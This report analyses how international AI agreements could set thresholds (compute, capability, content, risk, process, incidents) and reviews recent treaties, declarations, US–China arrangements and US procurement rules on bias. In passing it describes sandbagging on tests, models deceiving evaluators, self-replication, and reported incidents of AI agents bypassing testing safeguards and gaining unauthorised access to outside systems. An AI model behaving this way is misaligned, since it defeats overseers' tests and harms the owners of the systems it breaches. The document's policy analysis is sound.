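# Capability-Based and Content-Based Criteria for International AI Agreements

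## What a treaty threshold is and what it can be based on

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments make commitments about how they and the companies under their jurisdiction will develop and use AI systems. Governments rarely want these commitments to cover every chatbot and spam filter, so the agreement needs a criterion for which systems it covers and at what point its duties begin. Negotiators can base the criterion on what a model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, or on its outputs, such as whether its answers are biased or false. They can also set aside the model's behaviour and consider how much computation went into it, how its developer works, how much harm experts expect from the model, or how much harm has already happened.

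Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A treaty that simply covered "frontier models" would therefore cover different systems every few months, and an older model could fall outside it without becoming any less dangerous. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that an early official definition referred to "today's most advanced models", but the version from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul dropped the word "today's". Writers also disagree on what the term means. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival definitions based on relative capability, capability plus risk, and training compute, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and declines to fix a number.

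Many of these models now work as agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an agent in its glossary as an AI system that uses tools and acts on its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. It defines capabilities as what a system can do "in specific conditions", and these conditions matter a great deal for agents. A model that can only describe an attack in a chat window may be able to carry it out once someone gives it a command line and a network connection.

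### The four parts of a threshold

A treaty threshold has four parts: the thing measured, the value at which the rule begins to apply, the duty that follows, and the check on compliance. The European Union's AI Act contains all four, though it is a law and not a treaty.

The threshold is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One NVIDIA A100, a chip for AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵, roughly what a thousand such chips would perform in a year at that speed. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that value poses "systemic risk", so its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce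 the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Verification is the weak part of this system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical means of confirming them.

Each part can change independently, so two treaty drafts can both use a compute threshold and require very different things of the states that sign. The United States' Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until its rescission in January 2025, used the same measure with a value ten times higher and mainly required reports. Among treaty proposals, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates strict thresholds, above which an activity is illegal, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring.

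Even a simple count of operations requires a decision about which operations to include. The Act's preamble includes the compute that developers spend on fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. But they also cite estimates that these improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. A large gain in capability may therefore barely change the count under either definition.

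The fourth part works differently in a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that the other is following the rules, and it assumes that the likely cheaters are well-resourced states. A national regulator can fine a company that lies to it, but treaty partners have no such authority over one another, so they also have to agree on which event counts as the trigger, such as a developer's own report or a finding by a joint laboratory.

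### Capability-based and content-based criteria

A capability-based criterion applies to a model because of what the model can do in a test, whether or not it has done so outside the test. A content-based criterion applies because of properties of the model's outputs, such as bias, truthfulness or political slant.

Capability-based and content-based thresholds both fit the four-part form, and the clauses can look almost identical on paper. A capability-based clause could measure how many of 100 planted software flaws a model can turn into working attacks, set the value at 20, require notification above it, and have a joint laboratory repeat the test. A content-based clause could measure the share of false statements in a model's answers to a fixed list of questions, set the value at 5%, and keep the same duty and laboratory.

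The difference lies in how the numbers behave, and it turns on the distinction between capability and propensity, which is what a model tends to do as opposed to what it is able to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the distinction into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

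P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's level of ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty the model succeeds half the time, and more ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of an acceptable band, and A scales the peak to 1. Success falls away on both sides. A model with too little caution gambles recklessly, and one with too much never acts.

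Romero-Alvarado and colleagues class bias as a propensity, and one of their examples shows that a score for bias depends heavily on which questions the testers ask. A model biased toward red must choose the pot that holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, a slight bias is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the same model with the same bias can choose correctly. Unlike a limit on a capability, which needs one number, a limit on a two-sided tendency such as political slant needs a lower bound, an upper bound, and some agreement about where the middle is.

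The content of a system's outputs, though, can reflect its capabilities as well as its propensities. A truthfulness score, for example, combines two sources of false statements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes between them. A system may have failed to form an accurate picture of the facts, which is a shortfall in capability. Or it may assert something contrary to what it internally "believes", insofar as researchers can detect this, which the document calls dishonesty.

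### Capability, propensity and use

A treaty rule on exploit discovery, which means finding software flaws and building working attacks on them, could be based on a model's ability, a model's tendency or a person's act. One model can do this when a tester asks. Another, given a routine task and a network connection, tends to attack systems nobody told it to touch. A person may use either model to break into a hospital's computers. Each version of the rule would catch cases that the others miss. For example, a rule based on tendency would miss the first model, which has no inclination to attack anyone but would be more convenient for a criminal because it follows instructions.

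Propensity is also easier to shift. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) moves a model along a scale from −3 to +3 by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or business customer gives it. A measured tendency therefore belongs to the model together with its instructions, and a state that certified the model under one set could deploy it under another. Propensity still matters to capability rules. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted models' behaviour better from both kinds of measurement together than from either alone. A model may also tend to underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging, and that would spoil the capability measurement itself.

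A threshold based on how a model is used also depends on facts outside the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves, because harm also depends on what attackers do and how vulnerable their targets are.

### What else a threshold could rest on

By 2024, regulators in the United States and the EU were already using compute thresholds, and some AI companies had written capability thresholds into their safety policies. Koessler and colleagues compared these with risk thresholds, which industries such as nuclear power have long used, and distinguished the three by what each measures and how each can be used. In their scheme, compute thresholds are an initial filter for picking out models that warrant a closer look. Capability thresholds are the main trigger for extra safety measures. Risk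 thresholds directly set how much risk is too much, and would be the ideal basis for decisions if anyone could estimate the risk reliably.

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. Other industries limit risk directly. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Their AI equivalent would cap the increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage. Once such a cap is set, one can derive a capability threshold from it by mapping the paths from capability to harm and finding the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the acceptable level.

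To illustrate this procedure with invented numbers, suppose a model raises each hostile group's yearly chance of a successful attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With ten such groups in the world, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.009 a year. With a hundred groups, it rises by 0.09. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so anyone who sets a capability threshold this way has also guessed how many hostile groups exist. Koessler and colleagues still advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because capabilities are much easier to evaluate than risk. Two years later, Jackson and colleagues found that most threshold definitions were still largely qualitative, using phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that describe the right concern but are too vague to enforce easily.

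A process criterion is based on how a developer operates rather than on what its models can do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals that would regulate a developer's information security and governance as well as its models. Inspectors can audit whether a company guards its models against theft without knowing exactly what those models can do. However, a company with good practices can still build a dangerous model.

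An incident criterion is met only after harm or a near miss has occurred. Applying it requires no forecast, but someone must establish what caused the incident. Jackson and colleagues report that incidents are recorded selectively, and that the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part.

| Criterion | What it looks at | Earliest point at which it yields a figure or finding | Illustrative threshold |
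|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations in training | Before training, as an estimate | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Capability | Performance in a test | Once a trained version exists | 20 of 100 planted flaws exploited |
| Content | Properties of outputs | Once a trained version exists, under given instructions | 5% false statements |
| Estimated risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Before training, though very roughly | A set rise in the yearly chance of a major attack |
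| Process | The developer's practices | At any time | No protection against theft of the model |
| Incidents | Harm or near misses | After the event | One attack causing $1 billion in damage |

### Five tests for comparing them

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a metric on several grounds: it tracks risk, is cheap to measure, is hard to evade, gives a figure before development starts, and lets outsiders verify it. They had national regulators in mind. A treaty between rivals has to meet some further demands, which gives five questions to put to any criterion:

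- Can it be measured?
- Can rival states agree on what it means?
- Does it track serious harm that crosses borders?
- Can other parties check compliance?
- Does it leave states a reason to stay in?

Consistent measurement does not guarantee agreement between states. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same finding about a model. Two laboratories could compute the same bias score while their governments disagreed completely about whether it measured bias. The Singapore Consensus describes human disagreement over how AI should behave as fundamentally unsolvable, but says fair procedures such as voting can help people live with it. Unlike a company bound by a statute, a state can also withdraw from a treaty, and Scholefield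 and colleagues note that competitive pressure between states could lead them to neglect safety.

A threshold that meets one of these tests can fail another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes limits on the finished system's capabilities as preferable, but it limits training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. Compute can be defined and counted, but it is less closely linked to harm, and that link weakens over time as better algorithms get the same ability out of less compute. An AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described the same problem with red lines, the limits that an agreement would forbid anyone to cross: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the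 risk that prompted it.

When checking compliance, an inspector with full access to a model learns the most about it but could also take commercial or military secrets. That risk gives a government good reason to refuse the inspection or leave the treaty. The Singapore Consensus describes a possible way around this, in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests the evaluator runs. It still lists as open problems how much access each kind of test requires and how to build the infrastructure.

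## Which criteria states and campaigners have put in their texts

Since 2024, governments, scientists and campaigners have written both capability-based and content-based criteria into international texts. The only treaty among these texts, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, uses content-based criteria. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened it for signature in Vilnius.

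So far, the texts that use capability-based criteria are appeals. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. A year later, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders and ministers. The United States and China, meanwhile, have made two arrangements with each other.

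| Text | Date | Who signed or agreed | Binding? | Criterion | Number given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | March 2024 | Individual scientists and experts | No | Mostly capability: self-copying, cyberattacks, help with weapons | No |
| Council of Europe Convention | Open for signature since 5 September 2024 | 20 states and the EU; only the EU has ratified | Yes for parties, but not yet in force | Rights, including equality and non-discrimination | No |
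| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | September 2025 | Individuals and organisations | No | "Red lines", left for governments to choose | No |
| *Call for Control* | 21 September 2026 | 22 first signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission | No | Capability | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | United States and China | No | Incidents | No |
| Shenzhen understanding | 19 November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | No, and not in writing | Use in major military operations | No |

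None of the six texts gives the value of a threshold, the number at which a duty begins. The only figure in the IDAIS statement is the share of AI research budgets, at least a third, that its signatories want developers and government funders to spend on safety. Of the other three parts of a threshold, most of the texts include the thing measured, at least in outline, and several include a duty.

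The texts also differ in who signed them. The United States signed the Convention in 2024 but was not among the first signatories of the Call for Control, and China was in neither group. Of the two arrangements these governments made directly with each other, one depends on incidents and the other on how armed forces use AI, so neither uses a capability or content criterion.

### A treaty about values

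The Convention shows that a treaty can include value-based criteria even though governments disagree so much about values. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed* lists the prevention of discrimination among the Convention's main concerns. Article 10 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures so that activities involving AI respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination, as existing international and domestic law define them. Parties also undertake to work towards overcoming inequalities.

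The reference to existing law probably made agreement possible. It let the drafters avoid the dispute over what counts as bias by leaving each state's existing definition mostly unchanged. Suppose a hiring model rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The Convention doesn't specify how large a gap is too large or how to measure it. It requires a party to have measures in place, but whether the gap is unlawful depends on that party's own employment discrimination law. Two parties with different laws could treat the same model differently and both comply.

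As of 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, according to its page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Sixteen of the states signed in the first year, according to Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, and only four have signed since.

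Only the EU has ratified the Convention, which means accepting it as binding. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May 2026. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so the Convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

The generality that made the text easy to sign also weakened it considerably, partly through its wording. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, an analysis by the London barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, finds that the text mostly uses the language of encouragement rather than precise legal rights. For example, parties must "seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context," people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Each government can decide how much effort to make and which contexts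 are appropriate.

Companies are a bigger gap because they build nearly all frontier models. The Convention applies directly to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. For other private actors, each party may either apply the Convention's obligations or address the risks by other means. Three signatories have recorded a choice in the Dutch database. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU, the only party to have ratified the Convention, will rely on its AI Act. It will therefore apply a treaty about values to private companies through a law that identifies the most powerful models by training compute.

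Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the text. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* calls it a "get-out clause", alongside an exemption for national security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, thinks the treaty's flexible, technology-neutral principles make it more robust because new kinds of AI will not make them obsolete, but expects the exemptions to limit its effect.

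Another drawback appears only after signature. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) presents to Hungarian readers an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the Convention "expressive hard law". It is a binding treaty in form, but for now it works mainly as a signal because its institutions have not begun work. A government that signs can say it supports the first binding AI treaty without rewriting its laws. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose even before it ratifies.

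Portfolio gives two reasons why governments hesitate to go further. Parliaments and ministries need time, as they do with any treaty. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which will start work once the Convention is in force. It will have no power to punish anyone, but it will interpret the text and monitor how parties carry it out, and over time it could build shared expectations about what the duties require. General clauses leave such a body more to decide than precise ones would, so a government that ratifies a text with general clauses cannot be sure what it has accepted.

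The Convention shows that states as different as Japan, Georgia and the United States can write values into a treaty and sign it. It is much weaker evidence that a value-based criterion can determine which models a treaty covers, because the Convention does not specify which models it covers.

### Red lines without values

The IDAIS statement is far more specific about dangers. Its capability-based criteria rule out any system that can copy or improve itself unless people have explicitly agreed to this and are helping. Improvement includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The criteria also rule out systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and systems that substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

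The statement's rule on power-seeking forbids a system to "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", which is a matter of propensity or conduct rather than capability. A laboratory could measure everything the system was able to do and still not know whether it complied. The rule on deception requires that no system be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines. This protects the other rules, since without it a model could pass every other test by hiding what it can do.

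Much of the difficulty comes from words like "substantially", "serious", "unduly" and "consistently", which are used where a threshold would give a value. They have the same weakness that Jackson and colleagues found in phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Even "able" leaves room for disagreement. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, recalls that researchers at Fudan University reported in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed the self-replication line. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and concluded that none had.

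The IDAIS signatories knew that their lines needed more work, and called for methods to make them testable before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them. They were firmer about duties. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds", and developers to carry the burden of showing that their systems will not cross a line. They also wanted countries to lose access to global markets unless an international audit finds their domestic rules good enough. That sanction is unusually strong for a text that sets no numerical thresholds, and it would give exporting countries a strong interest in how the auditors decide what the text leaves undefined.

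The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but it does not choose the lines. It lists dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and human rights violations. It says the lines should build on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that all advanced AI providers are accountable to "shared thresholds".

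Some of the campaign's organisers then tried to fill in the details. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors in London for the Athens Roundtable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises their discussion, which covered both capability-based and content-based criteria. Participants discussed banning systems that update their own parameters in real time and keeping systems with "superhuman persuasion" off the market, both of which are capability criteria. They also discussed a content criterion that would prohibit outputs encouraging self-harm. A proposed ban on public models that can generate child sexual abuse material combines the two approaches, because it restricts the ability to produce a certain kind of content. Participants did not all agree on any of these proposals.

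Both families were hard to define. Participants had a fair idea of what worried them about self-improvement, but any particular limit would look arbitrary because AI systems already help to build other AI systems and the amount of help grows gradually. The Future Society describes the capability thresholds that would trigger stricter controls as "yet to be defined". For manipulation, participants disagreed about what should count as "material". They also noted how hard it would be to prove that a system had caused a particular psychological harm, since the effects vary between people and often appear late. More measurement would help to set a limit on self-improvement, but it would help less with manipulation until people agreed on what to measure.

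### The Call for Control

Heads of government took up the capability idea in a statement on 21 September 2026. It followed a number of incidents that summer, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The leaders named no cases, but wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

The President of the Republic of Finland published a list of 22 initial signatories. It includes both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the president of the European Commission, so the signatories came from 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India are not on it. The statement stayed open to other leaders, and by 28 October Bello counted signatories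 from 29 countries and the Commission.

The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model. They want independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

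Among the texts compared here, this is the closest that a group of governments has come to a capability-based trigger. It specifies what to measure (capability) and what states must then do (meet). A duty to meet is about the mildest available, which may be why so many leaders could accept it. Attending a meeting would demand little of a state, and states could then agree on something stricter there. The text leaves open which capabilities to measure and the threshold value, and it leaves verification to an institution that does not exist yet. Bello points out that states cannot act together on a threshold "they have not collectively defined and do not know has been crossed".

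The absence of the United States and China matters more for this text than for most because companies in those two countries build most frontier models. The Loop compares AI treaties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. An institution for AI could have the same problem. Norway and Kenya could set a threshold, but they would depend on American and Chinese cooperation to learn that a model had crossed it. The comparison is imperfect because the Call does not require signatories to give anything up, and the United States and China could still take part in the institution without having signed the Call.

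### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China agreed to something narrower in the same week, after President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. They announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical and differ mainly in the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the State Council promised it "in" November.

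The channel relies on an incident criterion, which still needs a threshold because neither government wants to be alerted to every chatbot malfunction. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at once that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that public documents still did not define a reportable incident, name anyone to staff the channel, or describe what should follow an alert.

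Outside experts have suggested different places to draw the line. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told the American state broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

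OpenAI said that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, and that the company had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's criterion would have required a call from Washington to Beijing, while Chan's probably would not have. Triolo's criterion would produce more and earlier alerts, but also more occasions for a government to reveal what its companies' models can do.

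Triolo said each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in New York about the dialogue's next steps. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A capability-based criterion could eventually enter the talks through pre-release testing, since two governments that compare their tests may find one they both trust. But Bessent was describing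 American expectations, and China's public summary of the arrangement did not list either topic.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This rule covers how AI is used, so it would apply equally to weak and strong models, and nobody would need to test them. But it leaves "major" and "involved" undefined, so an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is arguably involved.

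VOA reported that the Shenzhen understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks. The leaders did endorse a declaration with Russia's President Vladimir Putin that day, but the passage quoted in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) concerns nuclear war. An earlier agreement between President Joe Biden and Xi covered far fewer decisions but was better documented. In 2024, the White House published a readout of their agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

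The leaders discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit, and VOA had expected the promised November exchange "around or during" that summit. Accounts published after the summit, up to 24 November, describe no separate session of the dialogue and mention no alert threshold. Whether the exchange took place therefore depends on whether the leaders' discussion counts as one.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, written before Shenzhen, Lonergan (2026) treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War. Lonergan does not consider the dialogue or the channel arms control, because neither would restrain AI development in either country or change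 the balance between the two countries, and neither comes with verification or enforcement.

On this reading, the missing threshold is less of a failure than it first appears. A hotline can work without a precise definition of an emergency, as long as both sides are willing to answer. A hotline might also help negotiators find a threshold later. The Future Society argues that records of incidents can provide evidence for drawing and refining red lines, and a working channel would give the two governments some of the same evidence. But Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

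### The risks China names

China's documents suggest that the two governments worry about many of the same capabilities. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that the country's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves), models that deceive their evaluators, and models that break out of test environments. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the framework. Self-improvement and deception are also in the IDAIS statement, so a Chinese standards body and Western scientists have both put these risks in writing. No one has shown a similar shared definition of political bias.

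The framework is guidance, though, and creates no enforceable duty. It recommends that developers validate safety during training but gives independent evaluators no legal right to observe. China's binding rules apply mainly when a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and they include duties to control the content of outputs. Once the rules apply, regulators can examine how the company trained its model. But an unreleased model can have the capabilities the framework warns about and still fall outside these rules. Bello notes that the draft of the 2023 rules covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them.

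China has its capability criteria in a document without legal force and its content criteria in law. Zhao expects cooperation with the United States to start with incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state actors, but thinks rivalry over chips and advanced models will limit it.

### A word that could have marked a threshold

The difference between "AI" and "SI" in the September announcements could have consequences. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems that would be, in the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's phrase, smarter than humans across the board. No current system meets that definition. But Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 uses "Super Intelligence" to mean whatever "artificial intelligence" already covered.

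Bello argues that this removes a word that could have marked the point at which more capable systems need closer checks, because the order's definition makes every AI system superintelligent. Under that definition, the title of the proposed treaty to prevent the premature creation of artificial superintelligence would describe an agreement against creating AI of any kind, including spam filters. Washington has been urging its partners to adopt the new term. Bello suspects this is why the International Monetary Fund's steering committee wrote in October about "advanced intelligence technologies", a phrase that avoids both the old term and the new one.

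Drafters of a full treaty can easily repair this loss by defining the term in the opening articles, or by specifying a test instead of using the term. The loss is harder to repair in the press statements and spoken understandings that Washington and Beijing have produced so far. These have no article of definitions, so a reader of "SI incidents" must rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, which now depends on which government is using them.

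## Bias and truthfulness as treaty criteria

Defining a disputed term by a test helps less when people disagree about the test's correct answers. A test of bias or truthfulness needs questions for the model, a key of acceptable answers, a scorer to compare the model's answers with the key, and a pass mark, and each of these requires someone's judgement.

A common test for bias uses a prompt pair, two requests that are identical except for the group, party or position they mention. A model passes if it treats both alike. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the basis for the current American rules, describes a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races, which amounts to a failed pair.

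This pair is easy to score because a refusal is easy to recognise. But somebody had to choose it, and a tester with other concerns might have asked for pictures of company directors and counted the women. The scoring key also relies on a judgement that both requests deserve the same treatment. That seems right for speeches praising two political parties, but wrong for one essay arguing that smoking causes cancer and another arguing that it doesn't. If a model complies with both requests, the scorer has to compare tone, length and caveats, and an AI scorer may itself be biased. If the model treats the two requests unequally in 30 pairs out of 1,000, someone still has to decide whether that makes it biased.

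Truthfulness looks more objective than bias. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) checked the accuracy of AI systems and people who were trying to change strangers' minds about British policy. An automated pipeline extracted the checkable claims from each message and searched the web to verify them. It didn't use a fixed question set, because the claims came from the conversations.

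The first stage has to separate factual claims from opinions. A statement that immigration costs the Treasury a particular sum is a factual claim, and "immigration costs too much" is an opinion, but "immigration strains public services" could be classified as either. The second stage checks factual claims against whatever a web search finds. That is reasonable for a British study, but laboratories in Beijing and Washington could run the same software on the same transcript and reach different verdicts, because they would be searching different versions of the web. The researchers were comparing persuaders, so they didn't need a pass mark. Their results suggest that such a test can distinguish between models, since some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

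### The American rules on neutrality

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. It applies only to federal purchasing, and agencies may buy large language models (LLMs) only if the developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

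The order's description of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, which most governments would also call bias. But it also includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many researchers use to explain the unequal treatment they measure. If a user asks why one racial group earns less than another, a model could fail under an American answer key for mentioning systemic racism and under another country's for leaving it out.

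A developer may build in an ideological judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see it. Officials must let vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing material such as the system prompt or test results. States could copy this requirement into a treaty more easily than the rest, since they can require disclosure without agreeing on what is neutral.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells federal agencies how to carry out presidential policy, issued the implementing guidance in December 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, materials for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Depending on how they plan to use a model, agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests,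 such as prompt pairs on political topics. They can ask what the developer changed to comply with another government's regulations, so a company that had adjusted a model to satisfy Chinese or European rules might have to disclose this to a US agency.

Vought's guidance sets no list of questions and no pass mark. It exempts national security systems and will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. Its shortened neutrality principle refers to "ideological dogmas" but no longer gives DEI as the example.

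Agencies then wrote their own versions. A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Taken literally, this conflicts with truth-seeking. If a user asks how old the Earth is, the correct answer disadvantages the viewpoint that it is about 6,000 years old. Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using prompt pairs where feasible. The department can withhold payment from a contractor that fails to correct a breach, but the clause does not state how much bias counts as a breach.

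The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, adopted vaguer wording. Its March 2026 draft would have barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause, mandatory since 19 October, drops that ban and most mentions of the principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually and objectively. They must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model's outputs more biased or less truthful. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of a model at any time.

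Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the retreat. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes her as saying that the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She told Will that it "could mean very different things to different people".

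The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but the armed services and defence agencies can tailor the contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The Pentagon can therefore challenge a single answer without first measuring how often the model gives similar ones.

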